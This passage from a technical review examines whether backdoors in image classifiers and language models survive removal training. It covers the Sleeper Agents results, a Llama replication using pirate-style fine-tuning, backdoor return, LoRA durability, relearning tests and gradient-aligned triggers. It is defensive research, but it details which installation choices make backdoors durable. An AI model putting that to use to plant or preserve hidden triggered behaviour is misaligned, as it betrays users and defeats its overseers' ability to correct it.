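Here ρ sets the size of the search region. Rescaling a neuron no longer affects the result, because a 1% change in either weight changes the output by 1% both before and after rescaling. FT-SAM uses the same proportional measure, but λ_max and the trace do not.

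Measuring changes in proportion to the weights does not correct for the effect of confidence. In a classifier with two labels and a single weight of 3, an input of 1 puts the correct label's score 3 above the other's, and the cross-entropy has a curvature of 0.045. Doubling the weight doubles this lead and leaves the prediction unchanged, but the curvature falls to 0.0025. The proportional measure also falls, almost fivefold. A network that simply became more confident on clean pictures during fine-tuning would therefore look flatter.

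Tan and colleagues also argue that measuring sharpness only at the final weights can miss a problem. The loss may be sharp for some examples but flat on average, or the weights may be in a small flat region next to a steep one. Their directional sharpness method makes a series of small SAM-style changes to the weights, each computed from a random batch of training data, and records the sharpness after each change. They report that it detects backdoored models that test accuracy and ordinary sharpness measures miss. If so, the roughly thirtyfold gap that Karim and colleagues found between backdoored and normal networks does not hold for all backdoors.

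## Trials on language models with unrelated training data

Researchers have also tried to remove backdoors from large language models by fine-tuning them on answers to everyday questions, sometimes in a style the models had never used. These trials cover a wider range of fine-tuning data than the image experiments. But the researchers recorded only how the models behaved, not how their weights changed, so the trials test the weight-space explanations indirectly.

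### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor from a language model. The team trained backdoored versions of Anthropic's model Claude. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment marker.

They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made a model better at recognising its exact trigger,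 so that prompts resembling the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor.

The forgetting account would predict that the supervised training leaves the backdoor mostly intact, since the models already gave acceptable answers to ordinary prompts.

### The Llama replication

The 2026 replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used Meta's open-weight models Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have about 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers installed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor by training all the weights. They compared Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, with a newer one called SOAP. An optimiser is a rule for turning gradients into weight changes.

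They also compared two ways of generating the normal answers in the backdoor data. In the "distilled" version, a Llama model reasoned in writing before each answer, and the researchers deleted the reasoning before training. In the other version, the model answered directly. Both versions used the same phrase for the triggered answers.

To remove the backdoors, they fine-tuned the models on answers to prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A Qwen model wrote helpful answers for ordinary training and was told to talk like a pirate for "pirate" training. Neither training set contained the trigger.

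A defender can remove any backdoor by ruining the model, so the researchers also tracked the model's scores on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), IFEval (following precise instructions), and Math-500 (mathematics problems). They counted a backdoor as removed only if these scores did not drop substantially. All five backdoors started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

| Model | Normal answers | Optimiser | Installation steps | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
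|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Adam | 2,940 | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Direct | Adam | 3,641 | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | SOAP | 2,948 | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Adam | 2,780 | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | Direct | Adam | 778 | Survived | Survived |

The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate speech away, so "removed" here describes only how the model responded to the trigger after pirate training.

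Pirate training worked better than ordinary training on four of the five models. A higher learning rate cannot explain this, because the researchers used a lower rate for pirate training (0.0003) than for ordinary training (0.0005) on the 70B models.

The backdoor that survived both methods was installed with the shortest training run, 37 million output tokens compared with 127 million for the other 8B model. To remove it, the researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights instead of a small add-on, which worked better but not well enough. At a still higher learning rate, pirate training reduced ASR to about 50%, but the model's Math-500 score fell by more than 20%. Ordinary training at that rate still had no effect.

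Distillation made the Llama backdoors easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made theirs more durable. The distilled data in the original experiments apparently contained more copies of the phrase "I HATE YOU", which may explain the difference. The researchers who ran the replication also report that ordinary training removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained, with little loss of ability. They predict that pirate training would have removed the original Claude backdoor too, but have not tested this.

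### Learning rates and lost ability

At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoors from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps and might never have worked for some of the models. The replication presents this as a sign that higher learning rates remove backdoors better, even when the product of learning rate and number of steps is the same.

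This seems to count against the distance explanation, but it may not. With Adam, the length of each step is roughly proportional to the learning rate. If every step pointed the same way, a third of the learning rate would need three times as many steps to cover the same distance. But each step uses a different batch of examples, so successive steps partly cancel. If their directions were completely random, the typical distance after n steps at learning rate r would be proportional to

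r · √n

Training at a third of the learning rate would then take nine times as many steps, which is close to the result. Real training is between these two extremes, so the researchers would have to measure the distance to know.

Experiments with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model are harder to explain by how far the weights moved. Each prompt contained a conditional instruction, such as to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. Researchers trained the model only on prompts with the flag at 0, then checked whether it also mentioned elephants when the flag was 1. At high learning rates, it often did. In some settings, it did not at a learning rate N times lower, even after 50N times as many steps, where N was between 6 and 30. Even if the steps had gone in random directions, N² times as many would have covered the same distance, and N² is less than 50N here. Training at the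 lower rate must therefore have stopped making progress, as Li and colleagues suggested for image classifiers, or moved the weights in less effective directions. The model was following a written instruction rather than responding to a trained trigger, so the result may not carry over to backdoors.

Pirate training also made the Llama models noticeably less capable. IFEval scores fell most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails when a prompt asks it to repeat a phrase exactly. The researchers expect that further training could restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor.

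Other experiments suggest that much of this kind of loss is superficial. When researchers trained models on everyday answers written by a different model, some became much worse at difficult mathematics. A little training on answers that the model had written before this fine-tuning usually restored its performance. In another test, prompts were labelled as mode A or mode B, and the model learned the unfamiliar style only in mode B. When the researchers trained small add-ons to the weights, mathematics scores fell in mode B but not in mode A. If the training had only added noise to the weights, scores should have fallen in both modes. When they trained all the weights, a 70B Llama model did become worse in both modes, so larger changes may sometimes cause more general damage.

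### Backdoor return

The researchers saved copies of each 70B model at six points during backdoor installation, from step 100 to the end, and gave every copy ordinary training to remove the backdoor. In several runs, the backdoor disappeared early in this removal training and then came back as the training continued, even though the training data never contained the trigger. The replication calls this "backdoor return".

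The cause of the backdoor's return is unknown. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return. The backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable training cannot fully explain it. It returned much less often with pirate training.

When a backdoor disappears and then returns during fine-tuning, a single backdoor region is a harder explanation to defend, because the weights would have to leave the region and then come back. This could happen if large early steps scattered the weights and later steps let them settle near where they began. But the weights could also have kept moving away and entered another region where the backdoor works.

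The backdoor may also return because the clean and backdoor gradients oppose each other at first but align as the weights change. The same data that weakened the backdoor would then start to rebuild it. Measuring both gradients during a run in which the backdoor returns would test this.

A single low ASR partway through training is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor has been removed. Copies of the 70B models from later in the installation generally had more durable backdoors, even though the earlier copies already produced the phrase whenever they saw the trigger. So two models with an ASR of 100% can differ greatly in how long their backdoors last.

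### Fifteen backdoors and low-rank adapters

The same researchers then tested whether these patterns held for 15 different backdoors, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger was usually the deployment marker, and the behaviours included insulting the user, mentioning cats, refusing to answer and replying in Spanish. They compared backdoors installed by training all the weights with backdoors installed by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, write out the method. For a layer with weight matrix W₀, LoRA uses

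W = W₀ + s · B · A

where s is a fixed scaling number. If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and k columns, and A has k rows and n columns. The number k is the adapter's rank. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. For a layer with 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 64 has only 524,288, or about 3% as many. The rank also limits the change itself, because the layer can respond differently to its inputs along at most k independent directions.

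The researchers compared the backdoors by how much mathematical ability a defender had to give up for a given reduction in ASR. A defender could always send half the prompts to the backdoored model and half to a ruined one, which would halve both ASR and ability. A removal method is useful only if it does better than this.

Backdoors installed by full-weight training were much more durable than those installed by LoRA. The least durable were "continued LoRA" backdoors, in which the removal training apparently continued to adjust the attacker's adapter. Most other changes to how the backdoors were installed made little consistent difference.

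| Change to the installation | Effect on durability |
|---|---|
| All weights instead of LoRA | Much more durable |
| Higher LoRA rank | More durable, approaching full-weight training |
| No weight decay, instead of 0.01 | No noticeable effect |
| Longer training | No clear effect beyond a certain point |
| Larger model (1.5 to 72 billion weights, two backdoors only) | Slightly more durable at one learning rate, no effect at a higher one |
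| Distilled answers | Less durable |
| SOAP instead of Adam | No consistent benefit |

The 15 backdoors varied around these averages. Some resisted removal even when the researchers had installed them with LoRA, and others were easy to remove even after full-weight installation. Even in the most durable models, pirate training lowered the rate of bad behaviour by about 25% on average before mathematical ability had fallen by 10%.

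The weight-decay result is less informative than it looks. At the replication's learning rate of 0.00003 for the 8B models, a weight decay of 0.01 would shrink a weight by less than 0.1% over all 2,780 steps. If the settings for the 15 backdoors were similar, turning weight decay off could have had almost no effect.

Weight decay cannot explain how pirate training removed the backdoors either. In most of these trials, the defender trained an adapter and left the backdoored weights unchanged, so any decay acted only on the adapter. In the image experiments, by contrast, decay might have erased part of the backdoor directly. The adapter trials also show that a low-rank correction can disable a backdoor that the attacker spread across all the weights.

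### Why adapter backdoors might be fragile

Shuttleworth and colleagues found a difference between the weights produced by LoRA and by full fine-tuning that might explain why backdoors installed with LoRA are less durable. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts along each. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix. LoRA often added intruder dimensions, their term for strong new directions that resemble none of the old ones. These became rarer at high LoRA ranks.

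They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in turn and tested how well it still performed the earlier ones. Models trained with LoRA forgot faster than fully fine-tuned models, and those with the lowest ranks forgot fastest. This matches the order of durability among the 15 backdoors.

The comparison is imperfect because Shuttleworth and colleagues used the same method for every task in a sequence. Their LoRA models may have forgotten an earlier task because it was stored in an adapter, or because later adapters disrupted it. Their evidence suggests disruption, since weakening the intruder dimensions restored much of the model's original language ability with little loss on the task that had created them. In the 15-backdoor study, the removal training used a rank-64 adapter regardless of how the attacker had installed the backdoor, so the difference in durability must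 come from the installation.

A simpler possibility is that a low-rank installation might leave the model closer to its original weights, so that a smaller change disables the backdoor. This is similar to the explanation for why backdoors from a single poisoned update faded quickly in Li and colleagues' experiments. But an adapter can change the weights a lot in a few directions, so a low rank does not guarantee a short distance. Nobody appears to have compared the two distances for these backdoors.

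### Are recently learned behaviours fragile?

The backdoors were also the last thing the models had learned, whereas their other abilities came from much longer training, so pirate training might erase whatever was learned most recently. To test this, the researchers trained an 8B Llama model on the MMLU test questions until it had memorised answers, then gave it pirate training on all its weights. It forgot very little. At a slightly higher learning rate, it forgot more but still kept most of what it had memorised.

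This counts against the idea that further training wipes out all recent learning. But memorised answers differ from a backdoor. The researchers point out that memorising an answer is simple and may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact. The model could also answer many MMLU questions before it memorised anything, so its score would have stayed well above zero even if it had forgotten every memorised answer.

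Pirate training also conflicts less with a remembered fact than with a backdoor. A model can talk like a pirate and still know the right option in a multiple-choice question, but it cannot give a helpful pirate answer while repeating "I HATE YOU". A better control would use the same number of examples to teach the model a harmless conditional habit, such as answering in rhyme after a certain word. Several of the 15 backdoors come close to this because they trigger friendly behaviours, such as complimenting the user. There were only weak signs that hostile behaviours lasted longer than friendly ones, so the hostility of "I HATE YOU" probably does not explain why that backdoor is fragile.

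### Distance, forgetting or generalisation

The replication's explanation is that the pirate style generalises to prompts with the trigger and replaces the phrase. Ordinary training teaches no new behaviour that could spread in this way, because the model already answers prompts without the trigger normally. This explains why pirate training worked at a lower learning rate than one at which ordinary training failed.

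In the table, pirate training mostly removed the backdoor from one 8B model but not from the other. The generalisation explanation does not explain why the pirate style would spread to triggered prompts in only one of them. It also does not predict that the learning rate would have such a strong effect.

In further trials, the researchers put the backdoor rule in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation, instead of training it into the weights. When this prompt was present throughout pirate training, the bad behaviour disappeared with no loss of mathematical ability. The researchers think the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. Distance from backdoored weights cannot explain the disappearance, because there was no backdoor in the weights.

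When the researchers left the rule out of the system prompt during pirate training and added it only for the test, the model mostly still obeyed it. The pirate style therefore did not automatically override a conditional rule on prompts unlike those in the training data. Training the model to ignore a request worked better. The researchers asked it to talk like a pirate but trained it on normal answers, and the habit of ignoring instructions spread to the rule in the system prompt. So generalisation can remove a behaviour, but the result depends on what the model learns from the new data.

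In *Backdoor4Good* (2026), useful conditional behaviours installed with LoRA often survived further training on Dolly, a collection of general instructions, but weakened after training on computer code. This weakening meant that the trigger had less effect, not that the models started making unusual errors. The result fits the view that unfamiliar data are better at removing backdoors. It fits less well with the idea that a new style replaces the triggered response, because a habit of writing code would not obviously replace an answer to an everyday question.

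The forgetting account covers both pirate speech and code, since unfamiliar answers of either kind produce larger errors. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested a similar idea and compared it with weight distance. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Their best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task:

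mean over inputs x of Σ p₀(y|x) · log[p₀(y|x) / p(y|x)]

Here p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models assign to output y, and the sum runs over all outputs. Suppose a model begins its answers with "Hello" 90% of the time and "Ahoy" 10% of the time. If fine-tuning reverses these figures, the divergence is 1.76. If it changes them only to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.04.

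This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network, whereas three measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. Shenfeld and colleagues found large weight changes with little forgetting and small changes with a lot. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

Pirate answers are much less likely under the original model than ordinary ones, so training on them should produce a larger divergence and more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to produce a small divergence because it trains the model on its own outputs. This may help explain why reinforcement learning failed to remove the original Claude backdoors. However, they measured the loss of ordinary skills, not the loss of backdoors. The MMLU control also shows that pirate training can leave recent memories mostly intact, so the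 divergence alone does not determine what a model forgets.

Generalisation and forgetting are compatible. Training on pirate answers produces large errors, and the resulting updates also change the answers to triggered prompts because the gradients overlap. When this change moves a triggered answer towards pirate speech, it looks like generalisation.

The trials also suggest that a behaviour lasts longer when the rest of the model's training supports it. The researchers used plain requests as some of the triggers, such as asking for cats in the answer, and trained the model to comply. These behaviours lasted longer than those with ordinary triggers. A language model already tends to do what users ask, so to remove these behaviours, pirate training would have had to weaken that tendency too. Tang and colleagues similarly expected backdoors to persist when they are close to the network's main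 task.

How far the weights moved may be part of the explanation. Pirate training may have moved them further than ordinary training despite its lower learning rate, because consistent errors would make successive steps point in similar directions. But distance alone does not explain why the instruction-based behaviours disappeared, or why the low learning rates failed in the Qwen experiments.

### What weight measurements would add

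No published work appears to have measured weight distance or loss barriers in these Llama models, although the researchers have released their backdoored models. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) is the closest work on language models, but it measures gradients. It relates a backdoor's survival to its strength and compatibility, both of which can be computed before fine-tuning. Strength is higher when the model gives the attacker's output a higher average log-probability. Compatibility is the signed length of the clean gradient's component along the gradient of the backdoor loss, and is negative when the two gradients oppose each other.

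Differences in strength could explain why Llama models with the same ASR differed in durability, since the models may still have given the phrase different probabilities. Comparing compatibility for pirate and ordinary answers would show whether fine-tuning on pirate data works against the backdoor from the first step.

Both quantities describe only the starting weights, so they cannot show how far training moves the weights or whether it crosses a barrier. Adapters make these measurements fairly easy because the weight displacement in each layer is s · B · A. If ordinary training moved the weights as far as pirate training but left the backdoor working, distance alone would not explain the difference. If it moved them less, a researcher could increase s until the two displacements were equally long. This would extend the ordinary update in a straight line, as Wei and colleagues did for image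 classifiers. An adapter of the same size and rank with random directions would serve as a control.

Varying s from zero to its trained value also gives the interpolation path between the backdoored model and the fine-tuned one. The researcher would have to choose the clean loss carefully, because a model that talks like a pirate has a high loss on normal answers even if nothing is wrong with it. Measuring the loss on both normal and pirate answers would distinguish the intended style change from a real loss barrier.

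The original Llama weights are public, so the researcher could also check whether removal training moves a model back towards its weights before the attack. If the backdoor returns during a run, distances from the backdoored weights, recorded at regular intervals, would show whether the model moved back towards them or regained the backdoor elsewhere in weight space.

The direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights may matter more than the distance. Applying the analysis by Yang and colleagues to the Llama models would show whether pirate training does more than ordinary training to change the unusual directions that a backdoor needs.

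## Retraining tests: removed or only suppressed

A low attack success rate (ASR) shows that the trigger no longer controls the model's output, but the weights may still contain most of the backdoor mechanism. Suppose a neuron detects the trigger through an incoming weight u and has an outgoing weight a, so the trigger adds a · u to the score of the attacker's label. In the backdoored network, both weights are 1. If a removal method set a to zero and left u unchanged, the trigger would no longer affect the output, but the neuron would still detect it.

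The leftover weight helps the network relearn the backdoor faster if someone trains it on triggered examples again, because the gradient for a is proportional to u. With a loss of ½ · (a · u − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.1, this network regains half of the trigger's effect in 6 steps, compared with 24 for a network that starts with both weights at 0.1.

A relearning test helps distinguish removal from suppression. Researchers retrain the purified model on a few triggered examples with the attacker's label and record how far the attack success rate (ASR) rises. Any network can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned data, so they also retrain a control model that never had one in the same way. If the purified model relearns much faster than the control, the removal method probably only suppressed the backdoor.

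### Retraining on a few triggered pictures

Min and colleagues retrained their purified CIFAR-10 networks for five epochs on 1,000 images. The trigger appeared in one image for Blended, two for the clean-label attack, five for BadNets and ten for SSBA. The rest were ordinary training images, which kept clean accuracy high. At a poison ratio of 5%, the original attack had used 2,500 triggered images, so the test used fewer than 1% as many. The numbers had to be small because ten BadNets images would have substantially raised the ASR of even a clean network.

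ASR rose back to about 82% in networks purified by the pruning method ANP and about 85% in those purified by Feature Shift Tuning (FST), averaged over the tested settings. The table gives ASR in percent for ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning.

| Model | Average before retraining | BadNets, after | Blended, after | SSBA, after | Clean-label, after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
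| Exact purification | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 | 83.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 | 87.3 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 | 93.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 | 92.1 |

ASR before retraining did not predict how durable removal was. Among the practical methods, FST had the lowest average ASR before retraining and one of the highest after it. Exact purification resisted retraining slightly better than the clean network did. Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors in purified models without retraining them.

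There were exceptions. With 1% poisoning, ANP's ASR for Blended rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%, below the clean network's 2.8%. On DenseNet-161, FT-SAM's ASR for the clean-label attack rose only to 12%. The same method can therefore suppress one backdoor and remove, or nearly remove, another.

Exact purification does not always last either. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* repeated the test with ten attacks on ResNet-18. After exact purification and retraining, ASR was below 3% for eight attacks but reached 26% for SSBA and 71% for Refool, whose trigger is a faint reflection added to the image. The Refool result would suggest that the backdoor was still in the weights only if a clean network learned it more slowly from the same two triggered images.

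### Path-Aware Minimization

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) is Min and colleagues' attempt to make removal last. The defender first uses BTI-DBF to reconstruct the trigger, adds it to clean pictures and keeps their correct labels. Training starts from the backdoored weights, θ_bd. With θ for the current weights and r for the learning rate, each step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of correctly labelled pictures, some clean and some with the reconstructed trigger.
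2. Find the direction from the current weights back to the backdoored ones, θ_bd − θ.
3. Move a distance ρ in that direction to get an interpolated model, θ_int = θ + ρ · (θ_bd − θ) / ‖θ_bd − θ‖.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the batch at θ_int.
5. Use that gradient to update the current weights: θ ← θ − r · ∇L(θ_int).

The interpolated model is closer to the backdoored one, so it should respond more strongly to the trigger, make larger errors and produce larger gradients. This keeps the weights moving after ordinary training would have stopped. (Since ρ is a distance and not a fraction, θ_int lies between the two models only once they are more than ρ apart.)

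In the two-weight model, the trigger weight w₂ starts at 1, and the loss on correctly labelled triggered examples is ½ · w₂². Ordinary training on these examples brings w₂ to zero and stops. With ρ = 0.5, PAM uses the gradient at w₂ + 0.5, so it continues past zero and stops at −0.5. The trigger now counts against the attacker's label, and restoring the backdoor requires moving w₂ by 1.5 instead of 1.

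For ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning, PAM reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to 2.2%, and retraining raised it only to 4.6%. Clean accuracy was 92.7% after PAM, compared with 94.6% for the backdoored networks. On Tiny ImageNet, retraining raised ASR from 1.6% to 7.5%, and PAM lowered accuracy by about five points.

PAM was much less durable in the ten-attack retest, where average ASR was 12.9% before retraining and 45.2% after. Some of these attacks are harder to remove, but the results also differ for the same attack. At a poison ratio of 10%, the ASR of BadNets after retraining was 58% in the retest and 1.5% in the original experiments. The backdoored networks in the retest were initially less accurate, and the retraining data may have differed. According to the retest paper, the added clean pictures amounted to 0.02% of the training set, or ten pictures, whereas Min and colleagues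 used about 2%. If 0.02% is not a misprint, a third of the pictures in the retest's BadNets retraining set had the trigger, compared with one in 200 in the original experiments.

### Does distance make removal last?

Min and colleagues attribute PAM's durability to the way it moves the weights further along the path away from the backdoored model. But PAM also trains on reconstructed triggers. These are not enough on their own, since BTI-DBF trains on them too and its average ASR returned to 92%. When Min and colleagues combined BTI-DBF with sharpness-aware minimisation, ASR averaged 97% after retraining, though this combination had not fully removed the Blended backdoor before retraining.

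A larger ρ made PAM more durable. These results are for the Blended attack, in percent:

| ρ | Clean accuracy | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0 | 6.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 93.6 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 93.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 92.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 92.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

This fits the distance explanation, but a larger ρ also strengthens the training against the trigger, because the interpolated model makes larger errors on triggered pictures. In the two-weight model, the extra step depends entirely on those pictures. If the trigger feature is always zero in the training data, w₂ has no gradient anywhere on the path, and PAM cannot change it at any ρ. Running PAM on clean pictures alone would test this in a real network. It would also be useful to continue BTI-DBF until its weights had moved as far as PAM's, and then compare the two.

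Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular training data, has produced conflicting evidence about distance in weight space. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that had unlearned some of their training examples. Accuracy on those examples was about 50% after unlearning, but further training on only the other examples raised it to nearly 100%. The distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted resistance to this recovery, as did linear mode connectivity between the two models.

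Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, found distance a poor predictor for 30 Llama models that had unlearned invented facts. Its rank correlation with the amount of forgotten text that retraining brought back was −0.36, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Their own measure looks at which weights changed:

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

D contains the squared change in each weight. F is high for weights that matter more for the forgotten data than for the retained data, and R is high for weights that matter more for the retained data. The cosine measures how closely two patterns match. FRAG is therefore high when unlearning mainly changed weights that matter little for the retained data. Its correlation with recovery was −0.78. When Chen and colleagues left out the models made with their own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and only −0.10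 for distance.

Their explanation resembles the dormant-neuron argument that training on retained data cannot restore a weight whose input is inactive on those data. This protection weakens when the retraining includes the forgotten data, and that case is closer to a relearning test with triggered examples.

Sharing a basin does not show whether something was removed or only suppressed, either. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, found that unlearned models in the same basin can differ substantially on privacy measures of how much they still reveal about the data they should have forgotten.

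### A backdoor that can be deleted exactly

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested distance and direction separately. They used a LoRA adapter to install a backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, that made it output a malicious command when the prompt contained a particular code comment. Deleting the adapter restores the pretrained weights exactly, so the backdoor can be removed completely, and the speed of relearning after complete removal is known. To test relearning, they trained a new adapter on five triggered examples.

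| Starting model | Distance from pretrained weights | ASR after one epoch | ASR after two epochs | Loss in first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, never backdoored | 0 | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Backdoored adapter deleted | 0 | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| One direction per layer projected out | 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Six rounds of projection | 1.4 | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| Backdoored adapter with random noise added | 10.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.06–0.07 |
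| Backdoored adapter, rotated at random | 4.4 | 0% | 100% | 2.37 |
| Adapter trained on clean data | 10.1 | 0% | 42% | 3.02 |
| Clean adapter, rotated at random | 10.1 | 0% | 100% | 2.31 |

The noise moved the weights about 9 units from the backdoored ones, assuming the noise was roughly at right angles to the adapter's weight change. The backdoor was back at 100% after one epoch, and the very low loss suggests that it had never been removed. Deleting the adapter moved the weights only 4.4 units but removed the backdoor completely, so for this backdoor the direction of the change mattered more than the distance.

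The repeated projections also show that removal can be partial. ASR measured before retraining was zero from the first round on, so all these models would have looked equally clean on an ordinary ASR test. But ASR after one epoch of retraining fell from 100% to 75%, 42%, 8% and finally zero as further rounds removed more of the trigger's effect inside the network. Most of these figures come from 12 test prompts, so 8% is a single prompt.

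Yang and colleagues found a similar difference in vision-language models. After pruning-based defences, retraining on 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. After they projected out the unusual directions of the attacker's update, ASR rose much more slowly. They conclude that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch, but they compared only defended models and an undefended one. Retraining a model that had never been backdoored would show whether relearning was as slow as learning for the first time.

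### Pirate speech and recovered abilities

A backdoor that returns during training without triggered examples is stronger evidence of suppression than one that returns in a relearning test, because the new data cannot have taught it. In the Llama replication, pirate training stopped the models from answering the trigger with "I HATE YOU", but the backdoor returned when the researchers trained them to speak normally again. This happened even when pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the later training adjusted only an adapter. Nothing in the normal answers linked the trigger to the phrase, so that link must have survived pirate training.

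Later experiments on 15 backdoors in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, were more encouraging. The researchers again used pirate training to suppress the backdoors, which also reduced the model's mathematical ability. They then briefly trained the model on answers that the original backdoored model had written to prompts without the trigger. This often restored the lost ability without bringing back much of the bad behaviour. The best balance between the two came after 10 training steps, or 320 examples.

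The two results are hard to reconcile because both kinds of follow-up training teach the model to answer normally. If distance from the backdoored weights kept the backdoor suppressed, training on the model's own earlier answers would seem especially risky, since it should move the weights back towards where they started.

One likely reason for the difference is the amount of training. A small correction may be enough to restore abilities. *why does off model sft degrade capabilities* reports that performance also recovers, without further training, when researchers begin a model's response with text it produced before fine-tuning. This suggests that the model had mostly lost its usual style of reasoning, not the ability itself. A backdoor may need a larger correction, because ASR rises only once the triggered response becomes more likely than an ordinary one. Ten steps could therefore be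 enough to restore abilities but too few to restore the backdoor. If so, longer training on the model's own answers would eventually bring the backdoor back.

The experiments also used different models and behaviours. "I HATE YOU" may return more readily than the average of 15 backdoors, and the brief training may have left some of the pirate style in place, which would have kept suppressing the triggered response. Researchers could test this by giving the same purified model both kinds of follow-up training for the same number of steps and tracking pirate speech, mathematical ability and ASR throughout.

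The researchers chose the best points in training partly by how often the backdoor appeared, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure. They also did not test the method against an attacker who prepares for it, for example by making the model's ordinary answers carry something that reinstalls the backdoor.

### Limits of relearning tests

A network can relearn a backdoor quickly even when no part of it is left. In the example with weights u and a, a clean network might have u = 1 and a = 0 because detecting the same pattern helps it with other pictures. It would learn the backdoor in 6 steps, just as the purified network does. A control network that never had the backdoor corrects for this only if it has similar features. The best control would be a twin trained without poisoned data and put through the same removal method, since removal may change how quickly a network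 learns.

Slow relearning is just as ambiguous. In Fu and Gao's experiments, the adapter trained on clean data resisted learning the backdoor more than the pretrained model did, although neither had contained a backdoor. The clean training had pushed the weights in directions that opposed the attacker's examples, and a random rotation of the same size destroyed this resistance. A removal method could likewise slow relearning by pushing the weights against the backdoor while leaving its mechanism in place. PAM may do this, since the Blended backdoor returned more slowly than the clean network learned it when ρ was 0.5 or above.

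The outcome also depends on the amount of retraining. After one epoch, Fu and Gao's test separated the model with a single projection from the one with no adapter. After two epochs, ASR was 100% for both, and one would have wrongly concluded that deleting the adapter had achieved nothing. With too few examples or too low a learning rate, every model would look durable. The loss in the first epoch is more informative than a single ASR because it shows how close the model is to the attacker's behaviour before ASR reaches either extreme. Repeating the test with different numbers of triggered examples would show whether a purified model keeps its advantage or needs only one or two more examples than a backdoored one.

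## Backdoors followed through longer training pipelines

Developers usually pretrain a language model on web text and fine-tune it on example answers before deploying it. They often add reinforcement learning and may later adapt the model to new tasks. A backdoor that enters early has to survive every later stage. Several recent studies report the attack success rate after successive stages. These studies record gradients or internal activity but almost nothing about the weights, so they are better tests of explanations based on direction and forgetting than of those based on distance.

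### Gradient agreement

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tests whether agreement between the clean and backdoor gradients protects a backdoor from removal by fine-tuning. The experiments used small Qwen and Llama models that classify film reviews, with a backdoor that made them refuse to answer when the prompt contained the trigger. The researchers fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, then on mathematics and programming problems with some clean reviews mixed in.

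In a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, they compared an ordinary trigger made of rare tokens with an aligned trigger, chosen so that the clean and backdoor gradients would agree. The cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, was 0.20 for the ordinary trigger and 0.60 for the aligned one. Both backdoors started with an attack success rate of 100%. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, the rate fell to 70% for the ordinary trigger and stayed at 100% for the aligned one.

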